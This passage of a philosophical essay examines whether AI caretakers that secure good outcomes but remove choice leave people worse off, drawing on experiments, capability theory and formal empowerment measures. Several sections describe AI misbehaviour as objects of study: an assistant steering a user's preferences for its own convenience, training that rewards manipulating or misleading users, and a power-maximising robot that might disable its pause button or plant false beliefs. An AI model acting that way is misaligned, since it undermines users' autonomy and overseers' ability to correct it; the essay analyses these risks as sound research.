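*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that forecast far better than they could, unless they could adjust the result slightly. Distrust of the algorithms probably explains some of this, but it doesn't easily explain why a slight adjustment should help, because it would leave most of a bad forecast in place. Perhaps people wanted the forecast to be partly their own. If so, a little control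 was enough for them, which fits Dworkin's view that people need some control over their lives but not over every decision in them.

### Having more options

Most of these experiments keep the options the same and change only who chooses. In Sen's case of the four lives, by contrast, someone loses options but keeps the one she wants. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries about situations more like Sen's.

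Participants compared lists of hospitals available to two otherwise identical patients. For each of 15 pairs of lists, they said which list gave more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which list was better overall. Ferreira and colleagues count someone as valuing freedom intrinsically if she prefers the list with more freedom even though the best hospital on the other list is at least as good. For example, she might prefer {*x*, *y*, *z*} to {*x*, *y*} while thinking *x* is the best hospital on both lists.

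More than 80% of participants made at least one such judgement, but this was easy to do because they answered many questions. It is more informative that they made such judgements in 48% of the cases where they could have. In the other 52%, they did not consider more freedom enough to make a list better. The results were similar in all ten countries.

The answers are also relevant to the theorems about counting. Most participants judged how much *freedom* a list gave as if they were counting hospitals, a method Pattanaik and Xu thought naive. When participants judged which list was better overall, they mostly used rules that depended on how good the hospitals were, though these rules varied a lot from person to person. This fits van Hees's distinction between how much freedom someone has and how valuable that freedom is to her.

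The survey is the most direct evidence that many people share Sen's intuition. But the participants judged what would be good for somebody else, without having to give up anything themselves. They also judged which list was better overall, and a person might prefer the longer list because she thinks patients have a right to choose their hospital, whether or not choosing makes their lives better.

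People can feel differently about their own options. Ferreira and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which participants valued a menu less than their favourite item on it. In Suzumura and Xu's notation, they ranked (*x*, {*x*}) above (*x*, *A*), whereas someone who values choice for itself would do the reverse. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the participants were afraid of choosing badly from the larger menu. Some participants in the hospital survey also preferred the shorter list when a patient could make a very serious mistake.

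In the best-known experiment on having too many options, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered customers in a grocery shop either 6 or 24 jams to taste. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Psychologists call this *choice overload*, and it has been hard to reproduce reliably. When Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined the results of 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, though individual experiments varied widely in both directions. A later meta-analysis by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want.

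We can learn little from this about having no choice at all. A customer who would rather choose from 6 jams than 24 may still be annoyed if the shop picks one for her. Overload also depends on practical burdens, such as comparing options and worrying about mistakes. These burdens can outweigh whatever value choice has in itself, so overload doesn't prove that it has none.

The same is true of much ordinary delegation. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) observes that many people want an institution they trust to make decisions about their health or their pension, partly because they have limited attention and know they lack information. Someone who delegates her pension decisions for these reasons may like making decisions but think this one isn't worth the trouble. It is harder to explain in this way why people pay to avoid choosing between two equally good lotteries, because delegating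 that choice gains them no expertise and saves them very little work.

### From wanting to decide to being better off

Even if these experiments show that most people like to decide for themselves and will give up some money to do it, whether deciding makes their lives go better depends on what well-being is.

If well-being consists of getting what one wants, a woman who would pay up to 184 points to choose for herself is better off choosing whenever it costs her less than that. But then her preference for choosing is just a taste, like preferring fish to liver. Mill and Hurka thought choosing was good for people whether or not they wanted it. If they are right, choosing would still be good for people even if nobody in these experiments had paid for it, so the payments can't be the reason to believe them.

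People can also want things that do them no good. Sen distrusts the contentment of people who have learned to want little, and we should be equally careful about people who may have learned to want control. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found a preference for choosing in nine countries, but its strength differed starkly between them, with some sign that it varied with how people feel about hierarchy. Perhaps people in some countries have learned to value choice more than it deserves, or people in others have learned to do without something good, but we can't tell which from the payments.

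Asking people whether they want to choose may itself create part of their preference for choosing. Freundt and colleagues point out that their participants had to say whether they wanted to choose, and that a person might have been happier if someone else had picked a lottery for her without the question coming up. Someone may be happy for a friend to order lunch, but feel slighted if the friend asks whether she would like to give up her say. Even if she would then pay to keep it, that doesn't show that she is worse off when the friend orders without asking.

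On the other hand, the experiments may understate how much choice matters. The participants had presumably already chosen their clothes and breakfast that day, so the experiments measured what one more decision was worth to them. If each extra decision adds less value than the one before, as Freundt and colleagues suggest it might, a ward who makes no decisions could value her first one much more. The amount that people with plenty of choice will pay to pick a lottery doesn't show how much more.

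An average also hides the people who would rather not choose. If a hundred people divided as the online participants did, about 54 would give up 184 points to choose, 27 would give up 119 to avoid choosing, and 19 would not care. If all of them had to choose, the first group would gain 9,936 points and the second would lose 3,213, a net gain of about 67 points per person. Yet 46 of the hundred would gain nothing, and 27 of those would be worse off by their own standards. The group would do better if each person could decide whether to choose, although some of the 27 might not welcome that decision either.

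Someone who thinks choosing is good for everybody can reply, perhaps correctly, that the 27 fail to appreciate something valuable. But if people can be wrong about what choosing is worth to them, the 54 may be wrong too, so she needs a reason to trust their judgment that doesn't already assume choosing is good.

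## Does an AI that secures good functionings but removes choice leave a person worse off?

The people in these experiments gave up one small decision at a time, but a caretaker AI could take over most of a person's decisions. Imagine Clara, who is forty-one and has type 1 diabetes. She rents a flat by a river, teaches maths at the local school, and has dinner every Thursday with three old friends. She could have worked for an insurance firm in the city, moved to be near her sister, or trained as a nurse. She compared these four lives and chose the one she has, which is the best of them for her.

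### Five versions of the caretaker

We can compare this Clara with five others, each of whom has an AI that looks after her health, home, work and friendships and never makes a mistake.

1. *Matched life.* The AI gives Clara the life she would have chosen and closes off the other three. It picked this life because it suits most people like her, and it would have done the same if she had wanted to be a nurse.
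2. *Improved life.* The AI gives her a life better than any of the four, and closes those off. It knows of a treatment that replaces her daily injections, and it finds her a job designing maths courses, which she had never thought of and enjoys more than teaching.
3. *Delegation.* Clara asks the AI to run things for her. The other lives stay open, and the law guarantees that she can take back any decision whenever she likes.
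4. *Prediction.* The AI never asks her anything. It predicts what she would choose, always correctly, and provides it. If she had wanted to be a nurse, she would now be a nurse.
5. *Permitted delegation.* This is the same as delegation, except that no law protects her. She can take decisions back only as long as the AI, or the company that owns it, allows her to.

The table compares each arrangement with Clara choosing for herself. A "loss" is a loss by the standard at the head of the column.

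| Arrangement | Achieved functionings only | Capability set valued by its best element | Refined functionings | Decisive preference | Favour-independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched life | No loss | No loss | Some loss | Loss | Loss |
| Improved life | Gain | Gain | Better outcome, fewer alternatives | Better outcome, less say | Better outcome, less say |
| Delegation | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
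| Prediction | No loss | No loss | Loss, if only lives she can pick herself count as alternatives | No loss where she has a settled preference | Loss, if someone could make the AI ignore her wishes |
| Permitted delegation | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss | Loss |

The last two columns are about freedom. A loss in either column makes Clara's life worse only if that kind of freedom is part of well-being, as Pettit thinks.

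### Where the accounts disagree

The first two columns agree only because Clara chose well. Suppose nursing would have been the best life for her, but she would still have picked teaching. If the AI makes her a teacher and closes off nursing, she achieves what she would have achieved anyway, but she loses the best life in her set. If it makes her a nurse, she achieves more, but the best life in her set is unchanged. So anyone who thinks Clara would gain from being saved from a bad choice can't value her options only by the best of them.

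In the matched life, only refined functionings give us a reason to think that Clara's well-being has fallen, and that reason applies only to some parts of her life, just as choice matters to fasting but not to freedom from malaria. Being able to neglect her blood sugar would not make it any better controlled, but she can't be proud of refusing the insurance firm's salary if that job was closed to her.

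Friendship raises a different problem because the AI may not be able to supply it in this form at all. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview about his book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that if you want your friend to have what she wants, and she wants you to do something yourself, nobody else can do it for you. Clara's friends want her to come on Thursdays because she would rather be with them than anywhere else. If the AI has closed off every other way of spending Thursday evening, they still get her company, but it means less. This counts as a loss even if only achieved functionings matter, because the friendship itself has changed.

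The improved life involves some loss on three of the accounts, but it need not be worse overall. Clara no longer injects herself several times a day, and she likes her work more. Whether these gains outweigh the loss of her alternatives depends on how much those alternatives were worth, as it did for Jill the engineer, and we can't determine that from any of the three accounts.

"Better" here also means better *for Clara*, and people don't always choose what is best for themselves. Suppose her father is dying, and she would have left her job to nurse him, losing sleep, money and contact with her friends. The AI keeps her by the river and gives her father excellent care. Her well-being is higher than if she had nursed him, and she has also achieved her goal if she only wanted him to be comfortable. But if she wanted to look after him herself, she has failed, and she has a serious complaint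 about her agency even though her own life is going better.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to help people flourish, asks when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to say what flourishing is. It leaves both questions open. But Clara and the AI could agree completely about her flourishing. She knows that nursing her father will be bad for her, and wants to do it anyway. An AI that stopped her whenever a choice would lower her well-being would never let her make a sacrifice.

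Delegation does well on every account, but leaving alternatives open may not be enough. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that writers on AI assistance and control have paid too little attention to how people's decisions get framed. If the local hospital starts training people in their forties as nurses and the AI never mentions it, Clara won't apply, even though she is free to.

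A person is also not always better off being able to take a decision back at once. The philosopher John Danaher (2019) says in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* that he wrote the chapter using an algorithm that blocked distracting ones. Clara might ask her AI to make her wait a week before resigning, because she feels like resigning after every parents' evening. She has fewer options during that week, but she is more likely to do what she wants on the whole.

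Danaher also describes Gal's distinction between tools that carry out a user's stated preferences and tools that predict her preferences from data, often data about other people. He thinks the first kind obviously enhances autonomy and the second enhances it much less. But by the standard of decisive preference, a tool that predicts Clara's preferences is as good as one that carries out her stated preferences wherever her mind is made up.

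Refined functionings describe a life together with the set *S* of options it was chosen from. On this approach, whether the AI leaves Clara worse off depends on whether *S* contains only the lives she can pick for herself or also the lives the AI would have given her had she wanted them, as Sen's idea of indirect liberty suggests. Even if *S* contains all four lives, she has lost something if the activity of choosing is itself valuable.

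Permitted delegation differs from delegation only in who has power over Clara. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea of freedom to AI, and by that standard the company dominates Clara even if it never interferes with her. As with the potentate's subjects, we can see why she might object to this, but it is harder to find anything in her daily life that has got worse.

The law that protects Clara under ordinary delegation works only if somebody can enforce it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that an AI far more capable than its overseers has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere because of the gap in ability. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, such as by replacing officials or restricting their powers, but this doesn't close the gap. If no court could make the AI hand a decision back, Clara's case is one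 of permitted delegation, whatever her legal rights.

### Help that leaves nothing for her to do

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggests that if an AI predicts what people want and provides it, they might no longer be directing their own lives. He asks how much a very powerful helper can do for someone before that happens. In his main example, an AI has the goal that you make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves.

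On one view, you made 99.975% of the money. On the other, you made no difference, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given you the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do and lets you add your own earnings. If you would earn *e*, your totals are

topping up: *e* + (1,000,000 − *e*) = 1,000,000

flat gift: 1,000,000 + *e*.

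Every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer with the flat gift, but with the top-up you end up with the same total whether you earn nothing or a million. So the AI that makes the flat gift interferes less with your life, even though it gives you more money.

Now suppose the second AI gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, and would have changed the amount if you were going to earn more or less. You receive the same cheque and do the same work as before, but your work again makes no difference to the total. Yudkowsky accepts that this matters. He thinks people can reasonably want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do, and he calls this a desire not to be "optimized too hard" by an outside agent.

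This identifies a loss that the test of decisive preference misses, because an outcome can depend on a person's wishes without depending on what she does. Suppose Clara quarrels with a friend, apologises, and is forgiven. The AI knew that she wanted to keep the friendship and would have found another way to reconcile them if she hadn't apologised. If she had wanted the friendship to end, the AI would have let it end. So whether the friendship survives depends on her wish, but not on her apology. That seems worse than the case of the money, because the point of apologising was to put things right.

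Still, Yudkowsky argues mainly from what people want. By his argument, someone who doesn't mind being optimised loses nothing, unless directing their own life is good for them whether they want it or not. He also argues that an AI couldn't solve the problem by hiding how much it helps, because a person who wants a real love affair doesn't want a puppet that she mistakes for a lover.

His tentative solution is for the AI to improve the rules of the world and then leave people alone. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, as engineers use gravity. For Clara, this might mean cheap insulin, honest landlords and schools that are pleasant to work in, with nobody arranging her friendships. She would have more good lives to choose from, and she would make the choice herself. But some people would be worse off than under a caretaker, since a person who neglects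 her diabetes still becomes ill even when insulin is cheap.

### An AI that shapes what she wants

So far Clara's wishes have been her own. Now suppose she wants to move to the city, which would mean a lot of work for the AI. Whenever she brings it up, the AI mentions the noise and the rents. After three years of this, she wants to stay by the river. The AI predicts this correctly and keeps her there.

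On the first four accounts in the table, nothing is wrong with this. Life by the river may be just as good for Clara, all four lives are still available, and if she had gone on wanting the city, the AI would have moved her. Favour-independence does better if we count this sort of influence as interference, but a law that lets her take back any decision doesn't help if she no longer wants to.

An AI may do this without anyone intending it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that developers usually train AI as if people's preferences never changed. It argues that common training methods, including those for systems that recommend videos or products, can reward an AI for influencing what users want. An AI trained simply to satisfy people's future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

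Changing what people want can be good for them. Nussbaum describes women who did not consider themselves malnourished or their living conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Afterwards they were much less content, and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An AI that aimed only to satisfy the women's preferences would have had no reason to teach them this, because the teaching left them with more unsatisfied preferences.

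*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far, and how fast, an AI may shift someone's preferences. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI with their expected preferences under some baseline, adds up the gaps over time, and caps the total. It also caps the shift at any single step. Suppose that without the AI, Clara would have a steady 60% chance of choosing the city. With the AI, the chance is 50% after one year, 35% after two and 20% after three. The gaps are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, which add up to 0.75. If the total is capped at 0.5, the AI exceeds the cap in the third year.

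This cap would catch a large manipulation, but Nussbaum's programme might exceed it too, since it also changed people's wishes a great deal. *Constructive Alignment* is especially concerned with changes that leave a person worse off, but to apply that test we must already know what makes someone worse off. The baseline is also a problem. We can guess what Clara would have wanted without her AI if it arrived when she was thirty-eight, but there may be no answer if she has had one since she was three.

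*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) looks at the quality of a preference instead of the size of the change. It contrasts satisfying an AI-induced preference with the flourishing that comes from a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. The women in Nussbaum's example seem to pass this test. Clara might fail it if she would be angry to learn why the AI kept mentioning the noise. If she still preferred the river after finding out, it would be harder to say the AI had harmed her, though it would still have treated her badly.

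### An AI that never fails

With a reliable AI, Clara no longer has practical reasons to keep her alternatives, but if she depends on it completely, she may stop looking after herself. Yudkowsky compares this to the children of rich parents, some of whom never develop much strength of their own because they have a trust fund and don't need to.

This can gradually turn delegation into something closer to the matched life. After fifteen years Clara has forgotten how to work out an insulin dose, read a lease or apply for a job. The law still lets her take everything back, but she can no longer achieve much by herself. She can still live in the city if she tells the AI to arrange it, but she has lost the option of running her own life there.

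Danaher calls the general danger a crisis of moral patiency. A moral agent takes responsibility for what she does, while a moral patient is someone to whom good or bad things happen. People are both, but *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* argues that even friendly machines will make us more like patients by leaving us with less need and less desire to act. Danaher accepts that someone who loses agency in one part of life may gain it in another. If the AI looked after only Clara's health, she would have more energy for her pupils and friends. He worries because machines are moving into work, government and personal decisions at the same time, which may leave people with nowhere else to exercise their agency.

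In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies that Danaher must show both that AI will be friendly and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. The caretaker case assumes the AI is friendly, but Clara might still insist on planning her own lessons. Danaher's argument is also mostly about values that liberal societies depend on, such as respect for people's rights. Only one of his reasons directly concerns how well Clara lives, namely the ancient view that a good life consists in developing virtues such as courage and temperance. An AI that prevents every quarrel gives her fewer chances to develop courage.

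Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) is more optimistic. It argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten its end. Danaher sees automating the rest of life as a threat, partly because it blocks achievement and makes people passive recipients of well-being, but he thinks people could flourish in virtual worlds that technology creates and sustains. Bostrom proposes something similar, which he calls *artificial purpose*. A golfer, for example, sets herself the pointless goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, and the goal includes a rule against carrying it there. Clara could likewise take up a difficult game and forbid the AI to help.

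If Mill is right that people need to use their judgement and self-control, games may be enough, since a demanding game requires both. Games help less if Clara wants to be the author of her own life, because playing them gives her no say in where she lives or whom she sees. Bostrom thinks practical needs give people's lives a structure, like an insect's exoskeleton, and he accepts that removing them would be difficult.

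Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports Bostrom's suggestion that lives in his utopia could contain enormous pleasure and experiences of great beauty, which might make up for a loss of meaning, and that these lives might not lack meaning at all. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people can't do if AI does everything better. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other, so we can't tell whether the pleasure and beauty would be worth the loss. Clara's improved life raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

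### What people hand over to AI now

Nobody yet has a caretaker like Clara's, but many people already ask AI what to do about their health, work and relationships. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead a user to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values.

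To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The screening kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for inauthentic value judgements and severe potential for actions against the user's values were rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those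 about health, but in less than 1% of those about software.

In one pattern, users asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives, with instructions about when to send them, and seem to have sent them word for word. Some regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a user had acted against her own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message don't always come back to tell the AI.

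The users who regretted their messages had lost something like what Scanlon would have lost if someone else had picked his wife's present. But they still had the alternatives of writing the message themselves or sending nothing. In Clara's terms, they had delegated, and it went badly because the AI didn't write what they would have wanted to say. A perfect predictor would have prevented many of these regrets, though perhaps not the regret of someone who wanted the words to be her own.

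To decide whether a person is disempowered, Sharma and colleagues ask whether she sees her situation accurately and acts on her own values within it. They do not treat deferring to someone else as disempowering in itself, or object when people lose a skill they no longer need, such as navigating by the stars once they have GPS. They allow that even a prisoner can meet their standard. So Clara could have only one life open to her and still not count as disempowered, if she understood her situation and that life expressed her values.

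The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Users who had acted against their own values gave much less approval than average, often because they had already said they regretted it, but users who had come to believe something false gave more than average. If developers trained an AI on such ratings alone, they could reward it for misleading people who never find out. The researchers also tested a reward model, the kind of model developers use to score answers during training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

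## Models of AI assistance that count a user's freedom

By Sharma and colleagues' standard, someone with only one life open to her is not necessarily disempowered. Other researchers treat the user's options as part of good assistance. If they are right, we may be able to explain what is wrong when an AI closes off someone's alternatives, and perhaps train it not to.

### Basic rights and life plans

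London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen's notation to say when an AI system helps someone. They write a person's functionings as

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

As before, *x* stands for her resources and *f* for a way of using them. Her resources can include an AI system and knowledge of how to use it. The formula also makes explicit her personal characteristics, *c*, such as her eyesight and whether she can read, and her social conditions, *s*, such as whether there is a library nearby and whether custom allows her to travel to it. Her freedom is still her capability set, *Q*.

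London and Heidari assess the lives in *Q* in two ways. A function *r*(*b*) scores a life on fundamental capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and each capability has a minimum threshold. The lives in *Q* that reach every threshold form the subset *Q*\*. A second function, *v*(*b*), scores a life on each of the person's own considered goals. One life beats another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one, because London and Heidari don't add up the goal scores. The lives in *Q* that no other life in *Q* beats form the set *M*, the person's maximal life plans.

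An AI may affect someone's life only if it meets two conditions:

1. *Decent life.* She still has at least one life in *Q*\*.
2. *Life plans.* For every life that was in *M*, she can still reach some life that does at least as well on every one of her goals.

These conditions don't guarantee that the AI's effect is good, or even permissible. To benefit her meaningfully, the AI must also either improve the lives in *Q*\* as measured by the fundamental capabilities, or give her a life better than one in *M* without taking away any of the others, unless it replaces them with something as good. London and Heidari call lesser improvements weak benefits. A smart speaker that saves people from reaching for their phones to play music usually provides only a weak benefit.

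The formula for the first kind of benefit requires some life already in *Q*\* for the AI to improve on, but a person who can't reach every threshold has no lives in *Q*\*. Read strictly, the formula therefore leaves out lifting someone above a threshold for the first time, which London and Heidari consider the most significant benefit. They could fix the formula by also counting any change that gives a person her first life in *Q*\*.

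### Margaret and her assistant

London and Heidari give the example of an older person who may enjoy cooking but whose memory is getting worse. She finds it harder to plan meals and keep to a budget, and sometimes buys things she already has. Suppose this person, Margaret, has two goals, entertaining her friends and keeping her privacy, each scored out of 10.

| Life | Entertaining | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
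| Alone, without help | 4 | 9 |
| With her daughter | 7 | 3 |
| In a care home | 3 | 2 |
| Alone, with an AI assistant | 8 | 9 |
| Alone, with an assistant that reports to her daughter | 8 | 3 |

Before she has an assistant, she can choose only the first three lives. *M* contains living alone and living with her daughter, since each is better for one of her goals. An assistant that plans her meals, keeps track of what is in the cupboard and helps her follow the recipes gives her a life that is better than both, so it benefits her in a meaningful way.

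Now suppose Margaret's daughter is worried about falls and won't let her live alone unless the assistant reports what she does. Margaret can give better dinners than before, but no life open to her now has a privacy score of 9. This breaks the life-plans condition, and no number of dinners can make up for it, because in this model a gain in one goal can't offset a loss in another.

### Does the model value choosing?

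Suppose instead that the assistant is private, but it arranges Margaret's new life without asking her and closes off all the others. The life-plans condition still holds, because the new life is at least as good for both her goals as anything she had before. Under the model, the change even qualifies as a meaningful benefit.

Sen's case of the four lives gives the same result. If one number measures how good each life is, *M* contains only the best life, and removing the other three leaves *M* unchanged. The model is close to elementary evaluation here, except that it can recognise several best lives when a person's goals conflict. Because of this exception, closing off the life with her daughter before Margaret had the assistant would have broken the condition, even if Margaret was certain to go on living alone. So the model protects some options that a person will never take, but only if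 they are better in some respect than what she has left.

The decent-life condition uses *r* to score a life, *b*, without considering the set it came from. Two people with the same *b* therefore get the same score, even if one of them had no alternative. This is true even though Nussbaum's list includes practical reason and control over one's environment. To tell the two people apart, we would have to include the choosing in *b*, as Sen does with refined functionings.

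Margaret might also have a third goal, making her own decisions. An assistant that decided everything would then score badly on that goal, but this would be a loss only because she cares about deciding for herself. London and Heidari clearly think choice matters. They say it is a person's prerogative to choose among the lives in *M*, and they assess her freedom before she chooses. But their formulas protect her life plans, and give choosing no value of its own unless we write it into her functionings or her goals.

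### Paternalism and domination

London and Heidari allow some paternalism. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one is so absorbed that she steps onto the wrong train, so the other pulls her off. He is justified because he knows which train she would choose if she were paying attention, she is missing a fact, he has no time to tell her, and pulling her off does less harm than letting her go. If any of these four conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. Margaret's daughter is therefore not justified if she has misjudged how much her mother values privacy, or if her mother understands the risk of falling and wants privacy anyway.

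According to London and Heidari, unjustified paternalism always breaks one of the two conditions for permissible interaction, unless the choice at stake is insignificant. The private assistant that closes off Margaret's other lives is a counterexample. It had plenty of time to tell her about the new life and let her decide, so its paternalism is unjustified. Yet she has a decent life that serves both her goals, and the choice of where to live is significant. The assistant wronged her by not asking, and we can't detect that wrong by comparing the lives open to her before and afterwards.

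In their model, you dominate someone if you have enough power over her information or circumstances to make her live as you want, whatever her own goals are. Their example is a person who controls what a social media platform shows its users and spreads misinformation to win support for a political movement. As in Pettit's account, domination depends on how much power someone has. But the two conditions reflect this power only when someone uses it. If a company could make Margaret's assistant ignore her wishes but never does, every life in *M* is still available to her.

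### Machines that keep options open

London and Heidari don't intend their model as something to program into a machine. Other researchers have tried to program simpler measures of freedom into machines, mostly because a helper often doesn't know what a person wants.

An early example is Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, who trained helpers to increase a person's *empowerment*. The empowerment of a state *s* is

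*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is a sequence of the person's actions, *S* is the state she ends up in, and *I* measures how much the one tells us about the other. The maximum is over all the ways she might pick her actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach, so four reachable states give 2 bits. The helper maximises *R* + *c* × *E*, where *R* covers general aims such as avoiding collisions and *c* sets the weight of empowerment.

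In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person at the centre of a grid. A helper that treated every square as a possible goal and tried to infer the right one got the person to the goal in 50% of trials. In the rest, it put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The empowerment helper always succeeded. However, when the other helper considered only two goals, one of them correct, it always succeeded too, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average instead of 4.8.

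Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded a rough proxy for empowerment that was quicker to calculate, and 17% of the time when it didn't. But if *c*, the weight on empowerment, was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the craft stable and easy to steer but stopped the pilot from landing.

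Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to maximise

the sum over time of γ*ᵗ* × *C*(*sₜ*),

where *C* is how much choice another simulated agent, the leader, has in each state, and γ makes later choice count for less. One version of *C* counts the states the leader could reach within *n* steps. Another uses entropy:

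*C* = −Σ *p*(*s*′) log *p*(*s*′),

where *p*(*s*′) is the chance that the leader will be in state *s*′ after *n* steps.

In one scenario, the leader wanted an apple at the closed end of a corridor. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few places to go from inside. This gave the leader more choice but kept the apple out of reach. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to later choice stayed out of the way.

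The entropy version depends on what someone is likely to do as well as on what she can do. If she is equally likely to pick any of four lives, she has 2 bits of choice. If she has a 97% chance of picking one and a 1% chance of picking each of the others, she has only 0.24 bits, though the same four lives are open to her. A helper could therefore raise her score by making her less sure of what she wants.

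Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid this by asking how well a person could achieve each goal if she had it. Her power is

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the goals *g* she might have, and *V*(*g*) is her chance of achieving *g* if she tried. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives her log₂(4 × ¼), which is 0.

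The formula also allows for people's mistakes. If a robot can offer someone any number of options, each achieving a different goal, she has the most power with about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β is higher the more reliably she picks the right one. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6. Giving her 24 options, as on the larger jam display, would reduce her power from about 1.1 bits to 0.5. In the formula, extra options reduce her power only because they make her more likely to pick the wrong one.

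To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham give the robot the reward

*U* = −(Σ 2^(−ξ*W*))^η,

where the sum is over people. They set ξ = 1 and η slightly above 1. Suppose two people each have two options, so that the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes an option from one and gives the other a million, the sum is slightly more than 1, and the reward falls. So the robot can't make up for taking someone's last choice between two things by giving more choice to a person who already has some.

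In a small simulated world, a robot with this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and got out of the person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But Heitzig and Potham themselves identify more worrying cases. If the robot has a pause button and considers itself very good at empowering people, it may disable the button. It may also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs help them achieve their goals.

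We can compare the measures by returning to Sen's four lives and assuming that the person can reliably reach each of them.

| Measure | She keeps the best life and loses the other three | She gains a fifth life that nobody wants |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal life plans, with one overall goal | No loss | No gain |
| Empowerment | Falls from 2 bits to 0 | Rises from 2 bits to 2.3 |
| Entropy, if she picks the best life 97% of the time | Falls from 0.24 bits to 0 | Hardly changes |
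| Power, if she makes no mistakes | Falls from 2 bits to 0 | Rises from 2 bits to 2.3 |

Measures of empowerment and power reflect the loss that Sen describes, but they have the usual problem of counting options without weighing how much each one matters to the person. A robot that could open either a garden Margaret loves or two broom cupboards would score higher for opening the cupboards. Heitzig and Potham deliberately accept something like this because they think it is difficult to compile a list of fundamental capabilities, and they don't want a robot to rely on guesses about what people currently want.

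This is a sensible but instrumental reason for a robot to keep people's options open. It resembles Kreps's case of the diner who doesn't know what she will want tomorrow, except that here the helper doesn't know what the person will want. Du and colleagues found that inferring a person's goal works better than empowering her when the possible goals are few and include the right one. An AI that knew what Margaret wanted now and would want later would not need to keep other ways of living open to her as a precaution.

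### Autonomy and market efficiency

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics holds that, under certain conditions, people's separate choices in a competitive market lead to a *Pareto efficient* outcome, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. These conditions include that everything relevant to welfare has a price and that no single buyer or seller can influence prices.

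The theorem also takes for granted that the person who chooses is the person whose welfare is at stake, and that her preferences are her own. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that advanced AI makes both assumptions doubtful, and adds three main things to the standard theorem:

- Every AI system has a status. It may be a tool, a delegate that chooses for someone else, an agent whose own welfare counts because it directs itself, or a welfare subject whose welfare counts on moral grounds such as sentience.
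- Welfare is *W*(*x*, *r*, *s*), which depends on a person's goods *x*, her rights to autonomy *r*, and the institutions *s* that govern such matters as delegation and manipulation. This is much like Sen's *W*(*b*, *Q*), which also gives freedom a separate place.
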